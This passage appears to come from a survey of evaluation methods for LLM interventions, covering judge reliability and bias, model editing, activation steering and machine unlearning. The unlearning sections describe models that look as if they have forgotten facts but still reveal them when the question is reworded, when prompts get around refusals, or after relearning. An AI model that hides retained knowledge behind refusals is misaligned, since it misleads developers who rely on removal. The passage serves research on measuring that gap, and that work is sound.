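Fifteen people used the judge's rubric to rate analogy quality in explanations of 30 topics, without knowing how each text had been produced. Each topic had three explanations: an ordinary one, a steered one, and one from a model that had been asked for an analogy. The raters gave 1,318 ratings, which Xu averaged for each of the 90 texts. These averages had a Spearman correlation of 0.663 with the judge's ratings (confidence interval 0.534 to 0.763). Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.637.

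Much of that correlation could come from differences between the three kinds of explanation. If people and the judge both put all 30 ordinary texts last and all 30 prompted texts first, the correlation would be about 0.89 even if they ordered the texts within each group at random. The result is good evidence that the judge can tell whether a text uses an analogy, but weaker evidence that it can pick the better of two steered explanations.

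The judge also appears to have underestimated how much steering changed the texts. The table compares the human and judge averages for the same three models. The comparison is approximate because the judge's averages cover all 300 test topics, while people rated only 30 of them.

| Explanation | Human rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.32 | 2.73 |
| Steered | 3.16 | 3.34 |
| Prompted for an analogy | 3.80 | 4.07 |

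The human and judge ratings put the three kinds of explanation in the same order. But steering raised the human rating by 1.84 points and the judge's by only 0.61, mainly because the judge gave middling scores to ordinary explanations that people thought contained hardly any analogy. Steering achieved about three quarters of the improvement that prompting did by the human ratings, but less than half by the judge's. A judge can therefore rank interventions correctly and still be misleading about how large their effects are.

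Agreement also differed between models, with correlations of 0.807 for Qwen, 0.604 for Gemma and 0.502 for Llama. Xu attributes Llama's low value to the small effect of steering on that model, which left less difference to detect. But with only 30 texts per model, chance could explain much of the gap. People didn't rate fluency or relevance, so the study can't validate those two ratings, which also go into its overall score.

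### What makes a judge more or less reliable

Judges tend to do better when a question has a definite answer and the judge is given that answer. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, Qwen3-32B received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and judged whether the model was right. Its decision matched the human one in 92.67% of 300 cases. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of the same cases, so using GPT-5.4 as the judge would have changed relatively few decisions.

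Broad impressions are harder to judge. *T1-Bench* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of 60 conversations and found correlations of 0.457 for coherence and 0.525 for helpfulness. Both are statistically significant, which means only that a true correlation of zero is unlikely. For coherence, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.64. The human raters agreed with each other fairly well (alphas of 0.687 and 0.657), so their errors are unlikely to account for most of the disagreement with the LLM.

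*Play Favorites* (2025) also found that judges' ratings correlated more strongly with people's on qualities that people agreed about more. This could be because those qualities are easier to judge, or because less noisy human ratings allow a higher correlation.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two judges small enough to run locally against nine people who rated 300 responses. The average correlation between pairs of these raters was 0.967, so any large disagreement between a judge and the raters would be almost entirely the judge's error. The study also measured how consistent the judges were with themselves, which is a separate question because a judge can give the same wrong rating every time.

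### Known biases

Some judges rate longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing, which matters if an intervention changes length. In one of Xu's control tests, steering increased the average length of creative texts from 49 to 57 tokens. If a judge favored length, it could rate the steered texts higher partly because they were longer. Researchers can check for this bias by comparing outputs of similar length, or by asking people to rate pairs in which the judge preferred the longer text.

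When a judge picks the better of two outputs, its choice may depend on which output comes first, so researchers can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie. AxBench avoids this problem because its judge rates one output at a time.

A judge may also treat a text that stops mid-sentence as less fluent. Studies often limit outputs to a fixed number of tokens, so if an intervention makes answers longer, more of them will be cut off and the intervention will seem to damage fluency. The rubric therefore needs to specify whether an unfinished ending counts as a fault.

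Judges may also overrate their own text or text from related models, which researchers call self-bias. High ratings alone don't prove self-bias, because the judge's text may be better. Measuring it requires independent ratings of the same outputs, usually from people, to separate the bias from real differences in quality. *Play Favorites* proposes a statistical method for doing this.

Self-bias is a considerable risk in steering research because, as *MetaSteer* notes, a single large model often both generates and evaluates the outputs. The bias may also enter indirectly. If a judge writes the training examples for a fine-tuned model, the model will learn to write more like the judge and could have an unfair advantage over a steering method that leaves the original style unchanged. Using a judge from an unrelated model family reduces this risk but not the biases that many models share.

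Information in the prompt can also influence a judge's rating. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studied judges that decide whether entries in two databases describe the same thing. Some prompts revealed the supposed answer, which could pull the judge's rating toward it, an effect called anchor bias. Overall, three judges' ratings correlated strongly with human ratings, at 0.860 to 0.920. When the prompt revealed the answer, the correlations were only 0.228 to 0.412 for pairs that really matched, compared with 0.779 to 0.867 for pairs that didn't.

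Those figures show how a high overall correlation can come mostly from separating two very different groups, as may also have happened in the analogy study. They don't prove that revealing the answer caused the problem. People gave high scores to every matching pair, which left little variation for a judge to track, and each group contained only about 50 pairs.

### When a judge can replace a rater

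A correlation of 0.6 might be excellent if people barely agree on the quality being rated, but poor if they nearly always agree. The alternative annotator test (Calderon et al., 2025) therefore compares the judge with human raters instead of setting a fixed threshold. It requires at least three people to rate the same sample of outputs.

The test leaves out one person at a time. Suppose five people and a judge rate 100 outputs, and the researchers leave out Anna first. For each output, they check whether Anna's rating or the judge's is closer to the ratings of the other four people, with ties counting for both. The judge might be at least as close on 62 outputs and Anna on 55.

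Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, the test allows it to be slightly worse. Researchers choose this allowance in advance. If it is 0.1, the judge beats Anna if its share of 0.62 is significantly higher than 0.45, which is her share of 0.55 minus the allowance. They repeat the comparison for each of the other four people and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

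*MSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, compares its automatic judge with eleven people who decided whether responses met particular requirements. Cohen's kappa was 0.63 between the judge and the people and 0.56 among the people, so the paper describes the judge as statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator. However, the people could see the evidence the judge had given for its decisions, which probably made them more likely to agree with it.

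A test of whether a judge can replace human raters is easier to pass when the raters are inconsistent. If a rater often clicks at random, a mediocre judge will outperform them. That result justifies replacing the rater, but doesn't show that the judge measures quality well. The result is more informative when the raters are careful.

Using a model to replace one rater is different from using it to replace a whole panel. People tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel when researchers average their ratings, but repeated ratings from one model may vary less. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o rated a set of images 20 times. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.81 for arousal and 0.89 for pleasantness, but its repeated ratings varied less than those of different people.

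A scorer can match human judgments less well after an intervention, as Perspective API did after strict filtering and output selection, so researchers also have to compare its scores with human judgments on the modified model's outputs.

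## Judging the intended change and its side effects together

An edited model can state its new fact correctly in a passage that readers would still reject. When Rosati and colleagues edited a model to say that the French writer Paul Guimard was born in Russia, it described him as a cosplayer born in Russia in 1985. A check of his birthplace would count this as a success, even though the passage describes someone who doesn't exist.

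A metric's scores can closely match human judgments of whether the intended change occurred but still poorly predict how people would judge the whole output.

### Volunteers compare edited passages

For *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to rank passages from three versions of GPT-2 XL: the original, one edited with ROME, and one edited with FT+L, a form of fine-tuning that limits how far each parameter can move. The passages covered 50 invented facts, such as that Shanghai is the twin city of Tirana. The volunteers ranked each set of three passages for consistency with the new fact and again for fluency, which produced 150 rankings of each kind.

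Volunteers preferred ROME to FT+L on consistency 1.8 times as often as the reverse, but they preferred FT+L on fluency 1.3 times as often. In the Tirana example, the ROME model wrote about China's currency and slowing economy. All three volunteers who saw that set ranked ROME first for consistency and FT+L first for fluency. The automatic fluency score, n-gram entropy, did not reflect the volunteers' preference for FT+L on fluency, at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for FT+L.

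The fluency result is the weaker of the two. Because the volunteers had to break ties, a ratio of 1.3 means FT+L won about 85 of 150 comparisons. If the two methods were equally fluent, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight, even if the rankings were independent. A ratio of 1.8 means about 96 wins, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand.

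Rankings also don't show how large a difference is, and nobody asked the volunteers which passage was better overall. The study shows that an edit can improve one quality while harming another, but not which of the two mattered more to readers. The paper's composite score combines success on the edited prompt, success on paraphrases and accuracy on similar subjects, but leaves out fluency. ROME scores 89.2 and FT+L scores 66.9.

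### Keeping the rest of the answer

In *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked people for an overall verdict. They studied models that users can access only by sending and receiving text, so the editing methods change the prompt or the answer instead of the parameters.

In one example, the original answer was "Marcel Maupi was a French national," and the edit changed his nationality to Italian. After the edit, one method answered "Italian," and Song and colleagues' method answered "Marcel Maupi was an Italian national." Both answers get full marks for textual editing, which checks that the new fact appears and the old one is gone. Textual retention hides the nationality in the old and new answers and measures how many of the remaining words match. Ignoring punctuation, the short answer scores 0.29 and the full sentence 0.83.

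A second pair of measures uses small language models to compare meaning instead of words. Averaging each pair gives an editing score and a retention score, and the overall automatic score is the mean of the two.

People then rated 300 outputs in three ways. For editing, they gave 0 if nothing had changed, 0.5 if the edit was partial or left a contradiction, and 1 if it was complete. They reversed this scale for questions the edit shouldn't affect. For retention, they gave 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how well the rest of the answer matched the original. They also rated each output as a whole from 0 to 4.

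| Automatic score | Pearson correlation with overall human rating |
|---|---|
| Editing | 0.536 |
| Retention | 0.761 |
| Average of the two | 0.839 |

The editing score accounts for about 29% of the variation in the overall ratings, and the average of the two scores accounts for about 70%. The editing score correlated at 0.807 with the human ratings of editing, so poor measurement of the edit is unlikely to be the main reason for this gap. The overall ratings evidently also depended on something other than the edit.

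A score can explain differences between outputs only if the outputs differ on it. In the main tests on CounterFact, the five methods averaged between 79% and 97% on textual editing, but between 20% and 93% on textual retention. If the 300 rated outputs had a similar spread, most of them contained the right fact, and they differed mainly in style. The ratings therefore don't show that people care more about style than about facts.

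The rating scheme may also have encouraged people to value retention, because the study asked them to score it separately. Someone who only wants to know Maupi's nationality might be happy with "Italian." The paper doesn't say how many people rated the outputs or how well they agreed, so the exact correlations deserve less weight than the general finding that the editing score was not enough.

### Articles by edited models

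Rosati and colleagues asked raters for more detailed judgments of longer text. The raters read two articles per edit, one about its subject and one about a related entity, and rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements covered whether the new fact appeared, whether the old facts survived, whether the articles contradicted themselves or each other, whether they stayed on topic, and whether they sounded natural. Some articles came from an unedited Llama 2 model, some from the same model after a ROME edit, and some from the researchers, who wrote as if the edit were true.

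The human-written articles got the highest ratings. The unedited model scored higher than the ROME model on almost everything except including the new fact and staying on topic. The edit had its intended effect but made the articles worse in most other ways.

The raters agreed much more about the target effect than about the side effects. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55 for the new fact, 0.21 each for old facts and naturalness, and about zero for contradictions. Over all nine statements it was only 0.34, even after the researchers replaced the poorest surveys.

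To rate more articles, they trained a small model on GPT-4's ratings and half of the human ratings. Its alpha with the other half was 0.62, higher than the agreement among the human raters. But that figure pools all nine statements, and a model can gain some agreement by learning which statements usually get high ratings. When calculated separately, alpha was 0.78 for the new fact, 0.45 for old facts and 0.11 for naturalness. The model's ratings are therefore much more trustworthy for the target effect than for fluency.

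The table compares its ratings with results from the usual short-answer tests for one Llama 2 chat model on CounterFact. IKE puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt, and MEND uses a second network to compute the parameter changes. The fine-tuning method again limits parameter changes.

| Method | Short test: edit success (%) | Short test: locality (%) | Article: new fact (1–7) | Article: old facts (1–7) | Article: naturalness (1–7) |
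|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 1.2 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 31 | 73 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| IKE | 22 | 52 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| MEND | 49 | 92 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| MEMIT | 98 | 96 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| ROME | 97 | 94 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 6.1 |

ROME and MEMIT did almost perfectly on the short tests of edit success and locality. The locality test is supposed to detect side effects, but it missed a large drop in the rating for old facts. Fine-tuning did poorly on the edit success test but was the best method at getting the new fact into an article. Someone choosing a method by the new-fact rating would have picked fine-tuning, even though it produced the least natural text. One fine-tuned model introduced Tony Benn as "a British politician and Bostonian" and kept inserting "Boston" where other words belonged.

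Across all the edits, no short-answer metric had a Spearman correlation above 0.17 with any article rating. For old facts and for contradictions within a single article, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.05. Noise in the automatic ratings probably lowers these correlations, but the pattern in the table is too large for noise alone to explain.

The old-facts rating is also flawed, because some old facts ought to change. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is no longer in France, but the survey instructions count the omission of France as an inconsistency. The same rule applied to the human-written articles, which still rated higher than ROME's, so necessary changes cannot explain the whole drop. Some changes were plainly unnecessary, such as when an edit moved the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland and the model then described her teacher Denis d'Inès as Polish too.

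### Target scores that shrink in ordinary use

Newer work has shown that even the score for the target effect can be badly inflated. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues tested single edits in the usual way and then under conditions closer to real use, without feeding the model the correct answer while it generated its own. These are the results for reliability, meaning success on the question used for the edit, with a Llama 2 chat model on the ZsRE dataset.

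| Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 1.000 | 0.562 |
| MEND | 0.967 | 0.288 |
| ROME | 0.964 | 0.741 |
| MEMIT | 0.950 | 0.685 |

The four methods score nearly the same on the usual test. Under realistic conditions, ROME is well ahead, and fine-tuning falls from first place to third. The size of the drop depends on the dataset. On CounterFact, ROME fell only from 0.996 to 0.836, while MEND fell from 0.997 to 0.478.

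The realistic test corrects the measurement of the target effect, but a high score on it still wouldn't show whether the model had invented a cosplayer. Ren, Song and colleagues' 2026 tests cover more of the possible damage because they add mathematics to the standard editing criteria. Researchers who use several such scores have to decide what to do when the scores conflict.

### Combining ratings into one number

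A composite score settles such conflicts by formula. AxBench, whose judge rates concept, instruction and fluency from 0 to 2, uses the harmonic mean:

Composite = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

C, I and F are the three ratings. The composite is 0 if any of them is 0. The table compares the composite with the arithmetic mean.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean with zero rule |
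|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

With the arithmetic mean, an unreadable text can still score well by mentioning the concept and staying near the topic. The harmonic mean prevents this, and it can change which intervention looks better. Meng and colleagues' composite score is also a harmonic mean, computed from percentages. One version of MEND scored 100.0 on edited prompts and 97.0 on paraphrases but only 5.5 on similar subjects, because it gave the new answer for those subjects too. Its arithmetic mean is 67.5, well above the unedited model's 41.7, but its harmonic mean is 14.9, well below the unedited model's 30.5.

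The last row of the table is harder to defend, because a good, readable answer to the user's question gets the same 0 as gibberish if it doesn't mention the concept. A researcher testing whether steering works may want that result, but the person who asked the question would surely prefer the good answer. An unsteered model rarely mentions the concept, so its composite is already close to 0, and steering that ruined every output would score hardly any worse.

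The order of averaging also matters. Suppose half of a model's outputs mention the concept but ignore the request (2, 0, 2), and the other half answer the request but omit the concept (0, 2, 2). Every output has a composite of 0. If researchers average each rating first, they get 1, 1 and 2, and the composite is 1.2, even though no output both mentions the concept and answers the request. SteerScope avoids this by computing the composite for each response and then averaging.

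Any formula for combining ratings reflects someone's preferences, including one that weights them equally. A company that steers a model to stop revealing private addresses might accept clumsy prose, but a user who wants help with a letter probably wouldn't tolerate much of it for a concept they never requested. Song and colleagues' study is unusual in checking an equally weighted composite against people's overall ratings.

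### SteerScope's comparison with prompting

SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, measures far more side effects than AxBench. It applies 15 metrics to 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. One metric is for expression of the target concept. Eleven are for side effects:

- relevance and fluency, as rated by the judge
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and precise instruction following
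- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The other three measure how well the steering works in other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much its success depends on which training examples are used.

For each side effect, Yang and colleagues divide the change from the unsteered model by the metric's range, so that losses on different scales are comparable. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven results. A value of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the metric's range.

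On both models, any activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. In the prompting baseline, another language model writes a short instruction for each concept, and the researchers place it before the request. One of the strongest steering methods was A-PSR, which learns directions for every layer and adjusts their strength token by token. On the larger model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

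To see whether equal weights had produced this result, Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights for the eleven side effects. They counted how often no other method, at any strength, had both higher concept expression and a lower composite side effect than prompting. When all possible weightings were equally likely, this held for 99.83% of draws on the smaller model and 99.92% on the larger. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figures were 88.61% and 92.07%. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects is therefore more likely to find a steering method that beats prompting on both measures.

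An undominated method is not necessarily the best one, because the test varies the weights among side effects but does not specify how much the target effect should count relative to them. The table shows why this matters, using the smaller model's results on 50 concepts. DiffMean is the basic difference-of-averages method, and HyperSteer uses a separate network to create a direction from a description of the concept. All changes are in points on the judge's 0-to-2 scale.

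| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

In English, prompting is better than HyperSteer and DiffMean on all three ratings, so it comes out ahead however they are weighted. A-PSR gains about 0.35 more than prompting on the concept and loses about 0.37 more on relevance. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much someone needs the concept to appear.

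The average can also hide serious damage. A model that went from perfect to zero on one metric and stayed the same on the other ten would have a composite side effect of only 0.09. Gains on some metrics cancel losses on others, and a gain doesn't always mean the model got better. A model reduced to gibberish would probably score as safer because it can no longer give useful answers to harmful requests. Yang and colleagues found that different side-effect metrics ranked the methods differently, so they recommend looking at the separate results as well as the composite.

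### Following the trade-off as strength increases

Testing a steering method at only one strength reveals little about how it compares with other methods. These invented results show how such a test can mislead.

| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: concept gain | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Method A: composite side effect | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Method B: concept gain | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
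| Method B: composite side effect | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

B can reach a gain of 0.9 with less damage than A if its strength is increased, but only A can reach a gain of 1.2. A study that reports only the medium settings would miss both facts, and A would appear to have a stronger effect but do more damage. A curve of side effects against target effect shows both and doesn't depend on which setting the researchers chose. Choosing that setting by the score they later report would add a further bias.

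Yang and colleagues tested 14 strengths for most adjustable methods. Composite side effects generally grew with concept expression, though some weak interventions slightly improved unrelated scores. Prompting appears as a single point because it had no strength to adjust. Steering keeps an advantage here because it can reach levels of concept expression that the prompt didn't.

Their curves cover only one of the main choices. For methods that act at a single layer, Yang and colleagues always used layer 20, about 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% through the larger. They chose it because three of the methods had been developed for that layer. Other methods might have done better at a different layer.

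Curves also show where more steering strength stops helping. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered models that were summarizing conversations, news and scientific papers. They used strengths from −5 to 5 to try to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level of the summaries. With one Llama model, the topic score rose up to a strength of 2 but was lower at 5, where the text had broken down. Toxicity hardly appeared below a strength of 2, probably because of the model's safety training, and text quality was already falling by that point.

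The models first invented facts that suited the target, especially when the target was a positive or negative sentiment. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with it. A sentiment classifier would give the summaries with invented facts better scores, because a summary with an invented happy ending is more positive than an accurate one.

Prompting hardly affected summary quality but gave weaker control, particularly in small models. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance between control and quality. SteerScope tested prompting and steering only separately, so its result doesn't rule out that combining them works better.

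### Side effects outside the test battery

SteerScope would have understated much of the damage if it had used only English prompts. With DiffMean, for example, responses lost more than twice as much relevance and fluency in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English. Of the 13 methods compared across languages on the smaller model, 11 reduced relevance more outside English and 9 reduced fluency more, while most kept much of their effect on the concept.

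A test with a broad name may cover only a small part of its subject. SteerScope takes all its mathematics problems from the easiest level of a benchmark. This keeps the test easy enough for small models, but it could miss damage to harder reasoning.

A more serious gap is that SteerScope could miss invented facts like those Braun and colleagues found. Its relevance judge scores only whether a response is on topic and is instructed to ignore coherence and informativeness. Its fluency judge scores only the quality of the language. A steered summary with a made-up happy ending could therefore get 2 each for concept, relevance and fluency, a perfect composite. The other nine side-effect metrics use separate test questions, so they wouldn't check the summary against its source either.

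## Forgotten knowledge, which raters cannot see directly

Unlearning is harder to judge by reading than editing or steering, because its target effect is an absence. When an unlearned model fails to give a fact, a researcher might be making any of three claims:

- Silence: the model does not state the fact in this reply.
- Resistance to questioning: no ordinary question, however worded, gets the model to state it.
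- Removal: the model matches one that never trained on the fact.

A rater reading one answer can tell whether the model gave the information, but not whether the model could still produce it. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" to a question about an invented author. It might never have encountered the author, or it might have learned to refuse this question but still answer a rephrased one. The reply is the same in both cases, so more raters, or more careful ones, would not help.

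*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", describes the same gap in published evaluations. Most evaluations count a fact as forgotten when the model stops reproducing the reference answer, without comparing the model to a retrained one. This shows suppression, which may be all a developer wants, but it doesn't show that the training data has lost its influence.

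### What a reader can and cannot see

Readers catch some errors that automatic scores miss. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from TOFU, a test that uses invented authors. In one, a model trained with gradient ascent was asked about the professions of an author's parents and just repeated the word "always". Its ROUGE-L score and the probability it gave the original answer were both 0.00, but any reader would see that the model was broken.

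The other question was which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in. The original answer was that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." ROUGE-L had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the reply still contained the fact. Li and colleagues explain this by noting that probabilities must sum to one, so making one wording less likely makes others more likely, mainly those that were already likely. Many of those are paraphrases.

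Even in this case, a reader can't tell where the answer came from. English is an easy guess for a published author, so a model that had never trained on Hsiao's profile might give the same reply. An answer, whether right or wrong, therefore doesn't prove whether the model remembers the profile. Readers also need the right answer in front of them to recognize a leak, and the six people who checked the LLM judge for Singh and colleagues had it.

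### Asking the same question thirty ways

Testing whether a model's forgetting holds up under questioning requires many replies per fact. Singh and colleagues had three small language models each write five paraphrases of every question in their set of historical facts. They posed each of the 15 paraphrases once by itself and once after three solved examples from the retain set, which encourage the tested model to answer instead of refusing. A fact counted as forgotten only if the LLM judge found no correct answer to any of these versions.

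This worst-case questioning raised the measured share of retained facts by up to 43 percentage points compared with asking each question once. The largest increase was for RMU, a method that pushes the model's activations on forget-set text toward a random target. These models had been trained only on the original wording of the questions.

The original model's score also rose by 31 points, from about 45% to 76%, because it had more chances to answer. A single question underestimates what even an unmodified model knows, so not all of the 43-point increase reveals a flaw in unlearning. Further adding fill-in-the-blank questions and hints that gave the first letters of the answer raised the score of only one method, by one point.

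Repeated attempts also make lucky guesses more likely. If a model answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, it has a better than 99.9% chance of being right at least once in 15 independent attempts. Worst-case questioning would then count nearly every such fact as retained. Singh and colleagues criticize TOFU for its many yes-or-no questions and ask for specific names, dates and places instead. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a model that guesses right once in 50 attempts would still succeed at least once in 30 independent attempts about 45% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real attempts are not independent: a model tends to repeat the same guess. Measuring the true figure requires asking the same questions of a model that never learned the facts, and no such model was available for real historical events.

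A model can pass this strict test and still retain the facts. Singh and colleagues took models that had passed or nearly passed and trained them further on 200 questions about unrelated subjects such as geography and sports. The table shows the percentage of forget-set facts that the model gave in answer to at least one version of the question. KL-Div and their own method, JensUn, both train the model toward a refusal, but they use different measures of the distance to that target.

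| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 51 |
| KL-Div | 1 | 40 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 |
| JensUn | 0 | 3 |

The extra training contained nothing about the forgotten topics. It may have made the models more willing to answer, and guessing could then account for a few points, but hardly for 49. GradDiff must have left most of those answers recoverable from the parameters. JensUn did much better, although its figure rose to 23% when the extra training used the retain set, whose topics are closer to the forgotten ones. Doubling the unlearning steps reduced that figure to 3%.

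### Models with a known history

A model does better on silence and resistance to questioning as it says less about the forget set, but removal requires it to match a model that never learned the material.

The choice of ideal can decide which method ranks first. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. GradDiff came first, with 0.87, on a combined score for forgetting and usefulness. The paper then added membership inference, which uses a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data, and checked how closely each model's results matched those of a model retrained without the forget set. GradDiff fell to last place, with 0.009. Its forgetting score was 0.97, far above the retrained model's 0.31, so it had forgotten too much. The retrained model is the ideal that unlearning is supposed to reach, but it would get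 only about 0.47 on the simpler combined score, calculated from its published results.

Dorna and colleagues also used retrained models to test the metrics. Human ratings can't serve as the standard for removal, so they used a known training history instead. They trained 60 copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. All 60 learned the facts for 180 of TOFU's authors, and 30 also learned the facts for the other 20.

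The models in each group differed in ways that could make a superficial metric give wrong results. Some of the 30 with the target knowledge had learned it from the original questions and answers, some from paraphrased answers, and some from biographies. Of the 30 without it, some had no substitute training data, some had trained on the same questions with wrong answers, and some had trained on biographies of real celebrities. Training also varied across five learning rates and two stopping points.

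A good metric should give higher scores to the models that learned the facts. Dorna and colleagues call this faithfulness. They measure it with the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. ROUGE-L reached 0.79, so it ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. That is much better than guessing, but poor for a test that compares averages over 400 questions.

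Shared wording probably raised the scores of models trained on wrong answers, and different wording lowered the scores of models trained on biographies. Comparing the replies with paraphrased reference answers raised the area to 0.89. Extraction strength, which is based on how much of an answer a model must see before it can complete the rest exactly, reached 0.92.

The highest value, 0.95, belonged to truth ratio. Maini and colleagues introduced it with TOFU, and Dorna and colleagues changed the formula so that higher values mean more knowledge:

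Truth ratio = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrong))

Here p(correct) is the probability the model gives to a paraphrase of the correct answer, and p(wrong) is the probability it gives to a similar sentence with a false detail. Suppose the correct sentence says that an author's father was a mechanic, and the false one says he was a baker. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, the truth ratio is 0.75. If the probabilities were equal, it would be 0.5. Wording that the two sentences share affects both probabilities, and much of that effect cancels in the ratio. This probably helps the truth ratio separate the two groups. A person reading the model's reply could not estimate the truth ratio, because it depends on sentences the model did not write.

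### Tests after unlearning

A metric could separate these 60 models and still miss knowledge that an unlearning method has hidden. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) had checked for this earlier by scoring unlearned models before and after attempts to recover the knowledge, such as prompts designed to get around refusals, decoding the model's middle layers, and renewed training. If a metric measured what the model still knew, the scores before and after should be closely correlated. Extraction strength did best overall, and ROUGE-L was the least reliable under renewed training.

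A metric could be stable simply by giving every model the same score, so Dorna and colleagues combined faithfulness with two robustness tests, which they ran on about 400 unlearned models. They excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness. For each metric, they also excluded models that it did not classify as having forgotten, because they wanted to know whether its classifications of success would last.

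One test is quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. This adds no information about the forgotten authors, so if a score for knowledge rises afterward, the earlier low score was misleading. The other test is relearning, in which the researchers train the unlearned model for one pass through the forget set. If its score rises faster than that of the retrained reference model, which is seeing the facts for the first time, this suggests that some of the knowledge was still there.

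The metrics based on membership inference show why both kinds of test matter. Three of the four had a faithfulness of 0.92 or 0.93, but their quantization scores were only 0.48 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is best. Extraction strength had the best combined result, 0.85. ROUGE-L scored 0.93 under quantization, 0.48 under relearning and 0.70 overall.

### Measuring inside the model

All the metrics so far use a model's replies or the probabilities it gives to answers. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, add a measure of what the internal layers contain, the unlearning depth score. It needs three models: the full model, which learned everything; a reference model, which trained without the forget set; and the unlearned model. It works as follows:

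1. Feed the full model a question and its correct answer. Record the log-probability of each token that states the fact, such as "historical fiction" in an answer about an author's genre.
2. Feed the same text to the reference model. Copy its activations from one layer, at the positions just before those tokens, into the same layer of the full model. Let the full model's remaining layers finish the computation, and record how far the average log-probability of the tokens falls. Repeat this for every layer.
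3. Keep the layers where the fall exceeds 0.05. There, the full model carries information about the fact that the reference model lacks.
4. Repeat the copying with activations from the unlearned model.
5. For each layer kept, divide the fall caused by the unlearned model's activations by the fall caused by the reference model's, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Average these ratios, giving more weight to layers where the reference model caused a larger fall.

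A score of 1 means the fact is as absent from the unlearned model as it is from the reference model. A score of 0 means the full model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's activations. A model's score is the average over all examples.

The "historical fiction" example comes from a model trained to prefer "I don't know" over the original answers. The table shows four of the model's layers.

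| Layer | Fall with reference model's activations | Fall with unlearned model's activations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

At layer 13, activations from the reference model reduce the typical probability of the tokens to 27% of its original value. Activations from the unlearned model reduce it only to 74%, so the unlearned model still has most of the information. The score for this example is 0.209.

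The logit lens, a simpler internal measure, gave the same example an erasure score of 0.801. It converts each layer's activations into token probabilities using the full model's final decoding step. If unlearning changes how a layer represents a fact, this fixed conversion can miss the fact even though later layers could still use it. Copying the activations into the full model tests whether its later layers can use them.

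Lee and colleagues checked the scale with models trained on only part of the forget set. One trained on 18 of the 20 target authors scored 0.15, and one trained on 10 scored 0.50. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results. The score therefore roughly tracks the share of the forget set left out of a model's training.

It also shows that raters cannot tell from a refusal whether a model has lost the knowledge. One model had been trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors. Its average score was 0.076, and its score for people's names was 0.025, so the knowledge was almost intact. Only the yes-or-no questions scored high, at 0.624, and there were just 21 of them.

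### Why truth ratio fell to 0.542

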